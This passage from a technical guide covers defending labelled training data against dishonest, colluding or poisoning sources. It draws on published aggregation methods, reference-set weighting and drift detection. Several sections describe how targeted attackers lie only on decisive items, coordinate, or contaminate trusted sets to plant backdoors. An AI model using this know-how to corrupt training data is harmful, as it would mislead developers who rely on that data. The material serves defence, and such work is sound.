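In this simulation, Dawid–Skene with five labels per item did better than majority vote with seven.

The middle column comes from a rule that a company had used in production. Each labeller starts with a weight of 1, gains 0.1 for each vote that agrees with the consensus and loses 0.1 for each that doesn't, up to a maximum of 2. The weight of a labeller who agrees more often than not tends to rise to the maximum, so the experts and the mediocre labellers both ended there. With three labels per item, even the adversaries finished with a typical weight of 1.9. The rule began to identify them only with more labels per item, when their typical weight fell to 1.4 with five and 0.4 with seven.

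These adversaries were weak. They were only slightly less accurate than a coin toss, erred independently of each other, and did not try to hide. Dawid–Skene still beat majority vote by 3.0 to 3.5 points when there were no adversaries, so much of its advantage came from separating the experts from the mediocre labellers.

Dawid–Skene also treats all items as equally hard, so a labeller who happens to receive the hard ones looks inaccurate. Item response models, which psychologists developed to analyse exams, estimate the difficulty of each item as well. In the simplest version:

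probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A labeller with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on items of difficulty 0 and 50% of the time on items of difficulty 2. Other versions of the model add one number for how sharply an item separates strong labellers from weak ones and another for the chance of guessing correctly.

Wullschleger and colleagues tested these models on photographs of easily confused animals, with 20 labellers and about five labels per photograph. They replaced all the labels of some labellers with random ones, increasing the share of such labellers from none to half. Every method still worked when there were few of them, though the item response models generally did worse than Dawid–Skene. When there were many, the item response models generally did better. Wullschleger and colleagues call these labellers adversarial, but random answers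 are a mild form of attack because they don't push the result towards any particular label.

Their comparison also includes a case in which Dawid–Skene did slightly worse than majority vote. The dataset had 45,000 images in ten categories, and each image had about three labels from a pool of 747 people. With ten categories, each person's confusion matrix has 90 free numbers, and the average person had labelled only about 200 images, which is probably too few to estimate those numbers well.

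### Labellers who lie only where it pays

An attacker who knows that the developer weights votes by accuracy has a reason to be accurate most of the time. Suppose a source in the running example lies on a randomly chosen 5% of its items and works honestly on the rest. Its accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86. Its reliability weight falls from ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 to ln(0.86/0.14) = 1.82, which is 83% of an honest source's weight.

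| Share of items on which the source lies | Accuracy | Reliability weight | Share of honest weight kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 100% |
| 1% | 0.89 | 2.11 | 96% |
| 5% | 0.86 | 1.82 | 83% |
| 10% | 0.82 | 1.52 | 69% |
| 20% | 0.74 | 1.05 | 48% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |

A dishonest source can't outvote two honest labellers who agree. But two honest labellers disagree on 18% of items, and then the third label decides. If the source doesn't know which items those are, only about 18% of its false labels can change an answer. A source that knows can put all its false labels on those items and change more than five times as many answers with the same number of false labels.

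The liar may avoid even the small penalty shown in the table. When its vote decides an item, the model treats the false label as the probable truth, so it scores the liar as right and the honest labeller who disagreed as wrong.

Miao and colleagues simulated attackers of this kind, malicious workers who know every honest label and the method that combines them. These workers agree with the honest ones on items they can't overturn and lie only on items they can. On a set of 2,134 photographs of smiles, with about eight honest labels each, they changed nearly half of the Dawid–Skene answers when they made up 27% of the workforce. Workers who always contradicted the honest answer had little effect, because the model gave them very low weights.

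Just two disguised workers, with 250 labels each, were enough to change the answers for more than 10% of the photographs, or over 210. Some of these may have been photographs that neither worker labelled, because an attack also distorts the estimated accuracy of honest workers. In a separate test with 5% malicious workers, the model estimated that the disguised workers were highly reliable compared with the honest ones.

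The number of labels per item made a large difference. On a set of tweets with 20 honest labels each, the same attack changed no more than 2% of the answers. These figures count every changed answer, including any that went from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by somewhat less.

Attackers who target only a few items can do harm with less knowledge. Tahmasebian and colleagues simulated workers who lied about a chosen 10% or 20% of items and answered the rest truthfully. Dawid–Skene had been among the most robust methods against workers who lied about everything, but it was among the weakest against this attack. As the number of attackers grew, overall accuracy generally rose because they answered most items truthfully, while accuracy on the chosen items fell. A developer who tracked only overall accuracy would have thought the data was improving.

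Numerical ratings are vulnerable in the same way. Fang and colleagues attacked a set of 700 texts that 38 workers had rated for emotion from −100 to 100. When 10% of the workers were malicious, the attack introduced an average squared error of 93.69 into CRH's estimates, which corresponds to about 9.7 points on the scale. The malicious ratings always stayed within the range of the honest ratings for the same text, so a filter for extreme values would not have caught them.

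Fang and colleagues also tested two defences. One sorts each item's ratings from lowest to highest, splits them into groups and takes the median of the groups' weighted averages. An attacker who corrupts only the top group can't move the median far. But on weather forecasts with 30% malicious workers, the attack still caused a squared error of 14.57, equivalent to an error of about 3.8 degrees.

The other defence removes the workers whose absence would change the estimates most. It performed better, but it requires the developer to know how many workers are malicious. A developer who guesses too high will remove honest workers.

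Both Miao and Fang assume an attacker who knows how the developer combines the labels. Chen and colleagues dropped that assumption. Their attackers choose a method to plan against and hope the plan also works against the one the developer uses. They can also choose which items to label, as workers on many platforms can. Across four datasets and eight methods, attacks planned against Dawid–Skene or a simpler related method turned an average of 11% to 55% of the right answers into wrong ones, with malicious workers making up only 3% to 6% of the workforce.

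Those percentages understate the attackers' share of the labels. The five malicious workers each labelled half of the items. In the most damaged dataset, they supplied about 20,800 labels, or 45% of the total, while 176 honest workers supplied 24,945. In the other three, they supplied between 11% and 20%. A limit on the number of labels per worker would have made the attack much harder.

In that worst case, the attack planned against Dawid–Skene overturned 93% of that model's right answers but only 47% of the majority vote's. Weighting by reliability increased the damage because the model overestimated the attackers' accuracy.

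Hidden test questions would not have reliably exposed the malicious workers either. On ten test questions, they scored higher than the honest workers in two of the four datasets. In the other two, they got about 75% right, compared with 84% for the honest workers.

The attack depended heavily on seeing other people's labels. When the attackers could see the honest labels for only 30% of the items, and labelled only those, they overturned less than 2% of the right answers in every dataset. They also supplied fewer labels in that test, which explains part of the drop. Still, Chen and colleagues give developers a good reason to hide each worker's labels from the others.

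### Random assignment

If the developer decides at random who labels each item, colluders can't arrange to label the same items they want to corrupt. Suppose two of twelve labellers collude and each item goes to three people. Of the 220 possible groups of three, 10 contain both colluders, so they form a majority on about 4.5% of items. With five labels per item, two people can never form a majority.

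| Colluders among 12 labellers | Majority with 3 labels per item | With 5 labels | With 7 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5% of items | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 12.7% | 4.5% | 0% |
| 4 | 23.6% | 15.2% | 7.1% |

The protection weakens quickly as the number of colluding accounts grows, and one person with four accounts counts as four colluders. Tahmasebian and colleagues note that methods for finding such accounts usually rely on other information, such as internet addresses and the connections between users.

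Random assignment also doesn't stop a lone liar from breaking ties between honest labellers, though hiding the other labels helps because the liar can't tell where the ties are. Random assignment doesn't stop a source from building up a high weight over months of honest work, then exploiting it over a week of false labels.

### Testing for coordinated answers

Dawid–Skene assumes that labellers make errors independently of each other, given the true answer, and colluders violate that assumption. In the running example with three sources per item, any two sources share about 105 items a week. An honest pair agrees on about 86 of them. Two sources that copied each other would agree on all 105, which an honest pair would almost never do by chance.

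Careful colluders would coordinate less often. If a pair gives the same wrong answer on 5% of their shared items and otherwise works independently, their agreement rate rises from 82% to only 83%. Their shared mistakes make the collusion easier to detect, because they are both wrong on about six shared items a week, compared with about one for an honest pair.

The colluding pair wins the vote on most of the items it corrupts, so the developer needs another opinion to count shared mistakes. An independent labeller can recheck the items on which two sources outvoted the third. Allowing for the checker's own errors, an honest pair would appear to be wrong on about two such items a week and the colluding pair on about six. With 190 pairs among 20 sources, a few honest pairs will also reach six in some weeks, so the developer should add up several weeks of results before accusing anyone. Rechecking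 every two-against-one item would take about 1,800 checks a week, fewer than the 2,000 random checks in the original example.

Some models estimate correlations between labellers directly. Tahmasebian and colleagues tested one of these, Bayesian classifier combination, against attackers who optimised their answers as a group, and found it more robust than Dawid–Skene. They attribute the difference to how it treats correlated answers, although the two models also differ in other ways. Bayesian classifier combination was still vulnerable to workers who lied only about chosen items.

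### A few ratings from the developer

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) proved in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* that a small amount of verified data can replace the assumption that honest labellers outnumber the rest. In their setting, workers rate the quality of items, and a manager can rate a few items personally. A share h of the workers is reliable, and the others may answer however they like, including by coordinating. The manager wants to select nearly all the good items while letting in at most a share e of bad ones.

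The theorem shows that this is possible even if most workers are adversarial. If g is the share of items that are good, the amount of work grows in proportion to the following, apart from logarithmic factors:

ratings by the manager: 1 / (g × e²)

ratings by each worker: 1 / (g × h³ × e⁴)

Neither number depends on how many workers or items there are, so the manager's work stays the same as the dataset grows.

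Reliable workers tend to agree with one another. Adversaries can imitate that by forming a group that agrees on false ratings, but if 30% of workers are reliable, there is room for only three separate groups of that size. The manager can then pick the right group by rating far fewer items than the whole set.

The workers' task is much less practical than the manager's. If half the items are good, 30% of workers are reliable and the tolerance is 10%, the formulas give 200 items for the manager to label and about 740,000 for each worker. The formulas also omit constants that affect the true requirements. No one labels that many items, so the theorem is more useful as evidence that the problem can be solved in principle than as a practical method.

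The manager's ratings also have to include items on which the groups disagree. If a dishonest group always gives the opposite of the honest answer, ten ratings are plenty to tell the two groups apart. If it differs on only 5% of items, ten random ratings have a 60% chance of including none of those items, and the manager needs 59 ratings for a 95% chance of including at least one.

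## Checking whole sources against a small trusted dataset

All the methods so far need at least two labels for the same item, but often there is only one. For example, two vendors may each deliver product reviews they have already labelled, with no reviews in common. A developer can still check such sources if it has a trusted reference set, a small dataset whose labels it has verified. The developer can compare how well various models fit a source's data with how well they fit the reference set.

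### Discrepancy

A developer could train a model on the reference set and count the model's errors on each source. However, a model trained on only 100 examples would make many mistakes of its own, which would be hard to separate from the source's. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, avoid relying on one model. They consider every model that the training could produce, such as all linear classifiers, which add up weighted features of an example and answer "yes" if the total is high enough. The discrepancy is the largest gap that any of these models shows between the two datasets:

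discrepancy = maximum over all allowed models of |error rate on the source − error rate on the reference set|

In the running example, a model that always gives the true answer has an error rate of 0% on the reference set and 10% on an honest source's labels. No other model has a larger gap, so an honest source has a discrepancy of 10 points. A source that flips 100 correct labels a week has a discrepancy of 20 points.

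These figures assume that the allowed models include one that is always right, that the source and the reference set contain the same kinds of items, and that both are large enough for chance differences to be negligible. In small samples, some model will always fit one dataset better than the other by luck, and flexible models do this more easily. A neural network able to memorise both datasets could label every reference item correctly and every source item incorrectly, giving a discrepancy of 100 points even for an honest source. The measure is therefore most useful with simple models, such as the linear classifiers Konstantinov and Lampert used in their experiments.

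An advantage of discrepancy over many other measures of the difference between two datasets is that it leaves out differences that don't matter for training. If a source's reviews are unusually long but every allowed model has the same error rate on them as on the reference set, the discrepancy is zero.

### Turning the search into ordinary training

Checking every possible model one at a time would be impossible, but for yes/no labels there is a shortcut. If a model gets 70% of a source's labels wrong, it gets 30% wrong after the developer flips them all. It follows that:

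error on source − error on reference set = 1 − (error on flipped source + error on reference set)

The left side is largest when the sum in brackets is smallest, so the developer can find its maximum by training a model to minimize that sum. The developer flips the source's labels, merges the relabeled data with the unchanged reference set, gives the two datasets equal weight whatever their sizes, and trains a model on the mixture. If the best model gets 30% of the flipped source and 55% of the reference set wrong, the discrepancy is 1 − (0.30 + 0.55) = 0.15, or 15 percentage points.

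If the source resembles the reference set, the mixture contains opposite labels for similar items. No model can fit both, so the errors add up to nearly 1 and the discrepancy is close to zero. If all the source's labels were already flipped, the developer's flip restores them, so a good model fits the whole mixture and the discrepancy is close to 100 points.

The formula drops the absolute value, which doesn't change the result if every allowed model has an opposite that gives the reverse answers. Finding the model with the fewest errors is still computationally hard, so Konstantinov and Lampert minimise a smoother measure of error instead, which makes their discrepancies approximate.

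### From discrepancies to source weights

The next step is to decide how much each source should count in training. Konstantinov and Lampert choose weights that add up to 1 and minimise:

sum of (weight × discrepancy) + λ × √(sum of (weight² / number of examples))

The first part is small when most of the weight goes to sources that resemble the reference set. The second is small when each source's weight is proportional to the number of examples it supplies, which makes the best use of the data if all of it is good. The developer chooses λ, which sets the balance between the two parts, by repeatedly setting aside a fifth of the reference set and checking which value gives the best predictions on it.

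The solution has a simple form:

weight is proportional to number of examples × (cut-off − discrepancy)

A source whose discrepancy exceeds the cut-off gets no weight. A larger λ raises the cut-off. The table applies the rule to the running example, with 18 honest sources, two sources that each flip 100 correct labels, and a reference set of 100 items that the developer also trains on.

| Cut-off | Weight of reference set | Weight of each honest source | Weight of each tampering source |
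|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points or less | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 points | 3.2% | 5.4% | 0% |
| 25 points | 0.9% | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| 100 points | 0.6% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| No limit | 0.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

At one extreme the developer trains only on the reference set, and at the other it merges everything.

Related theory supports discarding the worst sources outright. In *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025) study estimation when each sample has a known probability of being corrupt. They find that the best estimators can, roughly speaking, ignore every sample whose probability of corruption is above a certain threshold. Developers don't know these probabilities, and the discrepancy is only a rough substitute for them.

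The Dawid–Skene model needs honest labellers to outweigh the rest. Konstantinov and Lampert's method doesn't need this assumption because it uses the reference set to decide which sources to trust. But an honest source can also have a high discrepancy, and therefore a low weight, if its items differ from those in the reference set.

### Tests on product reviews and animal photographs

Konstantinov and Lampert first tested the method on sources that were uncorrupted but often irrelevant. They used Amazon reviews of 957 products, each marked positive or negative, and treated every product as a separate task. For each product, the reference set was 100 of its own reviews, each of the other 956 products was a source of 100 reviews, and the test set was another 500 reviews.

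| Method | Average error on the test reviews |
|---|---|
| Weighted sources | 28.9% |
| Reference set only | 30.1% |
| All data merged | 31.2% |
| Median of separate models' predictions | 32.5% |

Merging all the data was worse than using 100 relevant reviews alone. Weighting was better than both, though by only 1.2 points. The simplest alternative was to adjust each source's features to the same average and spread before merging, which did nearly as well as weighting, with an error of 29.8%.

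In a smaller test, the target was always a book, and the ten other sources were a mix of books and unrelated products such as USB drives. As the researchers replaced books with unrelated products, training on all the sources merged together became less accurate. The weighted method's error rose only to about the level of training on the reference set alone.

The second experiment used deliberately damaged data. The researchers took 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal and trained models to recognise 85 attributes, such as whether the animal is black. They split most of the photographs into 60 groups of 500, used one group as the reference set and treated the other 59 as sources. They then corrupted between none and all of the sources in one of six ways:

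- giving every image the same label
- shuffling the labels
- shuffling the numerical features that describe each image
- blurring the images
- turning 30% of the pixels black or white
- swapping red and blue

The researchers tested 85 attributes with six kinds of corruption, which gave 510 comparisons for each number of corrupt sources. They averaged each comparison over 100 runs and counted a clear win only if the two methods differed by more than the sum of their standard deviations.

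| Corrupt sources (of 59) | Clear wins over merging everything (of 510) | Clear wins over the reference set alone | Clear wins over the median of separate models' predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115 | 505 | 47 |
| 20 | 267 | 497 | 172 |
| 30 | 370 | 487 | 336 |
| 40 | 438 | 475 | 469 |
| 50 | 468 | 442 | 504 |
| 55 | 479 | 325 | 502 |
| 59 | 484 | 0 | 499 |

The weighted method never clearly lost to any of these three alternatives. The median works well when most sources are clean but fails when most are corrupt. With 55 corrupt sources, the four clean ones still helped the weighted method beat the reference set in most comparisons. When all 59 sources were corrupt, the weighted method and the reference set performed equally well.

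The benefit of weighting also depended on the type of corruption. With ten corrupt sources, weighting clearly beat merging for 61 of the 85 attributes when every corrupt image had the same label, but for none when the images were blurred.

The advantage over merging shrank when only some of each corrupt source's data was altered, largely because there was less damage to prevent. Weighting clearly beat merging in at most 241 of 510 comparisons when half the data was altered, and in at most two when a fifth was. The altered sources were still worth using. Even when a fifth of the images in all 59 sources were altered, weighting clearly beat using the reference set alone in 404 comparisons. These corruptions were indiscriminate, however, and an attacker who chose which fifth to alter could do more harm without raising the discrepancy by more than 20 points.

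### Comparing sources with one another

Without a reference set, the developer can compare sources with one another. In *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (2020), Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues calculate the discrepancy between every pair of sources and trust a source only if it is close to at least half of the others. If more than half of the sources are honest, any tampering source that passes this test must be close to at least one honest source, which limits the harm it can do.

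The researchers proved that a model trained on the trusted sources approaches the best possible accuracy as each source supplies more data. By contrast, a classic result shows that no method can do this with a single dataset, however large, if an attacker can corrupt a fixed share of its examples. The same limit applies if a developer merges all its sources without keeping track of which example came from where. Records of who supplied what, which signatures can protect, therefore make it possible to learn accurately despite the tampering, as well as helping to assign blame.

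Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error above the best possible is at most:

1 / √(examples from all honest sources) + (share of corrupt sources) / √(examples per source)

With 18 honest and two corrupt sources that each supply 1,000 examples, this comes to 0.0075 + 0.0032 = 0.011. Learning from a single honest source would give 1/√1,000 = 0.032, about three times as much. An honest source therefore gains from pooling its data with the others, even though some are corrupt.

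The second term depends on the number of examples per source, so adding more sources doesn't reduce it if the same share of them is corrupt.

### The tampering that no method can remove

Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, found the same pattern in a simpler problem. Each source supplies a batch of k samples, and the developer wants to estimate how often each value occurs, such as the share of "yes" labels. An attacker can fill a fraction ε of the batches with anything, even after seeing the honest ones.

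The limit comes from chance variation. If half of the true answers are yes, an honest source's share of "yes" labels varies from batch to batch with a standard deviation of 0.5/√k. A corrupt source that raises its share by this amount looks like an honest source with a slightly unusual batch. If all the corrupt sources do this in the same direction, the average over all sources moves by:

ε × 0.5 / √k

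The shift is proportional to ε/√k, where ε is the share of sources that are corrupt and k is the number of samples from each source. Doubling the number of sources therefore leaves the shift unchanged if the same share is corrupt, while collecting four times as many samples from every source halves it.

Qiao and Valiant proved that even a developer with thousands of sources can't always notice that slightly too many of them lean towards yes. Suppose the true share could be either of two values that differ by ε/√(2k). The honest sources' counts follow a bell curve in either case, and the two curves overlap almost completely. The fraction of corrupt sources is large enough to fill in the difference, so the combined counts look exactly the same whichever value is true. Even with infinitely many sources, the developer can do no better than guess the midpoint, which is wrong by ε / (2√(2k)).

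In the running example, two of the 20 sources are corrupt, so ε is 0.1. The table shows the result in percentage points for different amounts of data per source.

| Labels per source | Standard deviation of one source's "yes" share | Shift in the average if both corrupt sources move by that much | Error that no method can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 50 (one topic in a week) | 7.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
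| 1,000 (one week) | 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 (ten weeks) | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

With a week of data, each corrupt source can change about 16 labels from "no" to "yes" without standing out. Together they change 32 of the 20,000 labels, which hardly affects the overall share of "yes" labels. The danger is greater on narrow topics, where each source supplies few labels and chance variation is larger.

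Qiao and Valiant also found a method whose error is proportional to ε/√k, so the limit can't be improved by more than a constant factor. Their proof applies only when fewer than one source in 900 is corrupt. The method's running time grows exponentially with the number of possible values, which doesn't matter for yes/no labels but makes it too slow for estimating how often each word appears. Researchers have since looked for faster algorithms, including in *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020).

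### Honest differences make more room to hide

So far, honest sources have differed only by chance. Real sources also differ because they serve different customers or collect different items. Qiao and Valiant allow each honest source to draw from a distribution that differs from the target by up to η. The error that no method can rule out then becomes:

η + ε / (2√(2k))

If honest sources can be off by two points, the limit for a week of data rises from 0.11 points to 2.11. Most of the increase is unrelated to tampering, since all the honest sources might lean the same way. But it also lets a corrupt source move its share by two points, or 20 labels a week, in addition to the 16 that chance variation hides. Collecting more data reduces only the allowance for chance, so the two-point allowance for honest differences remains.

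A source may also be honest but very unusual. Suppose two of the 20 sources have a "yes" share 6.7 points higher than the other 18. If both are honest, the developer should include their data, which raises the average by 0.67 points. If both are corrupt, the developer should ignore them. Nothing in the data distinguishes the two cases, so either choice could make the average wrong by 0.67 points. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) proves a general version of this argument for federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without sharing their data. The unavoidable squared error is at least proportional to the share of corrupt participants times the variance among honest ones.

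The same paper shows that filters can fail badly when honest participants have different data. In one experiment, five of 25 participants were malicious and copied an honest one. No filter could distinguish the copies from honest work, but they gave one participant's data too much weight. Krum, a well-known filter, produced a model with 90% accuracy when all honest participants had similar data, but only 37% when each had different kinds of images, because it discarded honest participants whose data was unusual. Plain averaging with no filter reached 93% in that second case. Averaging the contributions in random pairs before filtering raised Krum's accuracy to 53% and another filter's from 79% to 91%.

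A trusted reference set helps only if it covers the range of honest data. A set of only book reviews can't show whether an unusual source of phone reviews is corrupt. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) makes the same point about learning without a reference set, stating that no meaningful guarantee is possible unless there is a limit on how much honest participants differ.

### Weaknesses of trusted reference sets

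The trusted set becomes the obvious target, because an attacker who corrupts it can distort the judgement of every source at once. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested five defences that rely on a trusted set and found all of them sensitive to contamination. One detector caught 99.95% of poisoned images when its trusted set of 100 images was clean. With one poisoned image in the set, it caught 3.11%, far worse than deleting images at random. Another defence reduced a backdoor's success rate to 13% with a clean set of 1,000 images, but eight poisoned images in the set raised the rate to 82%.

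Discrepancy is less sensitive to wrong reference labels. In a reference set of 100 items, one wrong label changes any model's error rate, and therefore any source's discrepancy, by at most one point. It can narrow the gap between two sources by at most two points, so an attacker would have to corrupt at least five reference items to close the 10-point gap between an honest source and one that flips 100 correct labels.

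Careful checking does not guarantee that the trusted dataset is clean. People are fairly good at spotting wrong labels, but *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images that had correct labels and slightly altered contents.

Han and colleagues suggest keeping the poisoned examples that inspectors find and using them as a second reference. Their method compares each training image with both the clean and the poisoned examples. On a standard image dataset, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in each test of three clean-label attacks, and discarded less than 2% of the training data. The developer must already have found some poisoned examples, so the method can't provide the first warning of an attack.

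Doing without a reference set is also risky, because a filter that learns what normal data looks like from the training data itself can learn from the attacker's examples too. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes attacks that got past several such filters. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam detector's error rate from 3% to 24%.

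Keeping the reference set secret offers some protection. Sources don't have to answer its items, as they would hidden test questions, so the developer never needs to share them. However, Konstantinov and Lampert describe a version for private data in which each source receives the reference set and calculates its own discrepancy. They suggest secure hardware to prevent a source from misreporting the result, but a dishonest source would still learn which topics the set leaves out. A random set of 100 items has about a 37% chance of missing a topic that makes up 1% of all items. Even if the topic is present, flipping all its labels raises a source's discrepancy by only about one point, which chance variation would easily hide.

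The other objection is that the reference set may have to be so large that the developer could train on it and do without the untrusted sources. Some defences do need a large set. Han and colleagues mention one that assumes a developer has verified 20% of the training data, or 10,000 images in a common benchmark. It becomes much less accurate when only 0.5% is verified. For a small task, training on the verified data alone may well be the better choice.

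However, checking sources usually takes less data than learning the task. In the photograph experiment, 500 trusted images were enough to judge 59 sources. When ten of those sources were corrupt, the weighted method clearly beat the reference set in 505 of 510 comparisons. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) gives a theoretical reason. If the untrusted data narrows the possibilities to m candidate answers, the number of verified examples needed to choose among them grows only with the logarithm of m. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 therefore takes about three times as many examples.

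*A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) takes this idea to an extreme. Suppose each reviewer gives yes/no answers on ten random items and the good reviewers never make mistakes. As long as more than one reviewer in 1,024 is good, the number of verified answers needed to recover almost all the others doesn't grow with the number of items. But the number of reviewers has to exceed the number of items raised to the tenth power. Even with only two items per reviewer, a dataset of 1,000 items would need more than a million reviewers, and over a quarter of them would have to be good.

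## Detecting change in what a source produces

Agreement rates and discrepancies depend on labels from someone other than the source, while drift detection needs only the source's new output and its baseline. The baseline can be fixed, or it can roll forward so that it always covers the previous ten weeks, for example.

### What to monitor

The simplest thing to track is the share of each label. In the running example, an honest source labels about 50% of items "yes" each week, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points.

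The developer should also track the share of "yes" labels within each kind of item. Suppose a source's 1,000 weekly labels cover five topics equally, and half the labels on each topic are normally "yes". If the source changes 50 labels from yes to no on one topic, its overall share of "yes" labels falls by 5 points, or 3.2 standard deviations. On that topic the share falls from 50% to 25%, or 7.1 standard deviations. If the source also changes 50 labels from no to yes on another topic, its overall share stays at 50%, but the share on each of the two topics still shifts by 7.1 standard deviations.

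But with 20 sources and five topics there are 100 comparisons a week, so a 1% false-alarm rate per comparison produces about one false alarm a week. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation for a software library that checks datasets, describes two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of comparisons. To keep the chance of any false alarm among the 100 comparisons below 1%, an alarm would require a change of more than about 3.9 standard deviations. The change on the single topic would easily exceed that threshold. The other correction limits the share of alarms that are false, which catches more real changes but produces more false alarms.

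The text or images that a source supplies have other measurable features, such as length, vocabulary or brightness. A developer can also convert each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model calculates so that similar items get similar lists. Changes in these features may reveal that a source has started to supply different material, including material for clean-label poisoning. They can't reveal label flipping. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) points out that a detector that doesn't use labels can detect a change in the items but not a change only in how someone labels them.

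Working patterns are another signal. If a source used to take twelve seconds per label and now takes four, something about its work has changed. It may have hired faster people, started guessing or handed the job to a language model.

### Comparing new output with the baseline

For counts of labels, the usual comparison is the chi-squared test:

chi-squared = sum over labels of (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

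Suppose a source changes 5% of all its labels from yes to no. The baseline predicts 500 of each label, but the developer counts 450 yes and 550 no. Chi-squared is 50²/500 + 50²/500 = 10, a value that an honest source reaches in about 0.16% of weeks. If the developer sets the alarm at 6.63, an honest source triggers it in 1% of weeks, while this source triggers it in about 73%.

That calculation treats the baseline share of 50% as exact. If the baseline is a single earlier week, chance affects both weeks, and the same change gives a chi-squared of only 5.0. A ten-week baseline gives 9.1, so most of the benefit of a long baseline comes from the first few weeks.

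Banks have a similar problem. They build a model that predicts which customers will default, and later need to know whether their new customers still resemble the ones in the original data. Their most common measure is the population stability index:

index = sum over categories of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

By convention, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, and an index of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. For the source that changes 5% of its labels, the index is (−0.05) × ln(0.45/0.50) + 0.05 × ln(0.55/0.50) = 0.010. This is a tenth of the lower cut-off, even though the change is statistically significant on the chi-squared test. The source would have to change about 155 labels a week to reach 0.1.

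The customary cut-offs ignore sample size. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) discusses this weakness. With only 50 labels spread over ten equally common categories, an honest source would have an average index of about 0.2 by chance alone, so the same cut-off that misses tampering in a large sample raises false alarms in a small one. The index is infinite if a category is empty in one period.

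A developer can set the alarm threshold by simulation, drawing many random samples of the right size from the baseline, calculating the index for each, and choosing the value that only 1% of them exceed. For 1,000 yes/no labels that value is about 0.007, so an index of 0.010 would trigger the alarm.

Numbers such as response times need a different comparison. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test looks at the share of values below each possible cut-off:

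distance = largest value of |share of new values below x − share of old values below x|

If a source gave 30% of its labels within ten seconds during the baseline and 45% this week, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is at least 0.15. With 1,000 labels in each period, chance produces a distance above about 0.073 in 1% of comparisons. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is most sensitive to changes in the middle of the distribution. For changes in rare events, DataEval recommends the Anderson–Darling test, which gives more weight to the extremes. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also requires values with a natural order, so it doesn't suit categories such as topics.

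With very large samples, such tests detect even tiny changes. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of two groups of 100,000 customers, one with 50% men and the other with 50.5%. Under the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a difference this large has a 0.15% probability of arising by chance, yet few bankers would care about it. They propose measuring the size of a change independently of the sample size, and suggest that a change starts to matter at 0.1, which is exactly the score of the source that changes 5% of its labels.

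One of DataEval's tests deals with the same problem by treating any batch of more than 75 items as if it had 75. If a developer applied that limit to the share of "yes" labels, a fall from 50% to 45% would be less than one standard deviation and would go unnoticed.

These remedies make sense for someone checking whether a model still works. They are riskier for a developer looking for tampering, because half a percentage point of 100,000 labels is 500 labels, and an attacker who concentrates them on a few chosen cases may need far fewer.

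### Comparing text and images

An embedding may contain hundreds of numbers, and testing them one at a time misses changes in how they relate to each other. Maximum mean discrepancy compares whole items instead. It requires a similarity score for any two items, usually one that is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Then:

MMD² = average similarity of two old items + average similarity of two new items − 2 × average similarity of an old item and a new one

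If the source hasn't changed, old items resemble new ones as much as they resemble each other, and the measured difference between the two batches is close to zero. To find out how large a difference chance can produce, the developer pools all the items, splits them at random many times and recalculates. With enough data, the usual similarity score can reveal any difference between the two distributions. The calculation becomes slow for large batches because the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of items.

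Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old items from new ones. If it can't do so on held-out items, the two sets are probably alike. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that the classifier rates a random new item as more likely to be new than a random old one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. This method can find subtle combinations of features, and a developer can check which features the classifier relies on. The same idea helps detect when a vendor has swapped one language model for another.

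The table shows the simpler measures for the source that changes 5% of its labels from yes to no. It also includes overlap, the share that the two distributions have in common.

| Measure | Value with no change | Value when "yes" falls from 50% to 45% | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared, 1,000 labels | about 1 | 10 | 6.63 for a 1% false-alarm rate |
| Population stability index | near 0 | 0.010 | 0.1 by custom, 0.007 by simulation |
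| Overlap | near 1 | 0.95 | none agreed |
| AUROC, using only the label | 0.5 | 0.525 | none agreed |

If the source instead changes 25 labels from yes to no and 25 from no to yes within the same kind of item, every measure in the table stays at its no-change value. The agreement rate still falls to 78.8%, so relabelling would reveal the tampering after about 1,500 checks. A classifier given each item with its label might also detect the tampering, but only if the flips follow a pattern, such as a brand name in every affected text.

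### CUSUM

False alarms accumulate when a source is tested every week. An honest source with a 1% chance of triggering each weekly test has a 41% chance of triggering at least one in a year. Each test also uses only that week's data, so a shift too small to trigger the test in any one week goes undetected no matter how long it lasts.

Looking more often makes the first problem worse. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated a stable stream of yes/no results and applied an ordinary test set to a 10% error rate. The error rate was about 10% when they looked once, but when they reran the test as data arrived, the chance of at least one error soon exceeded 10%.

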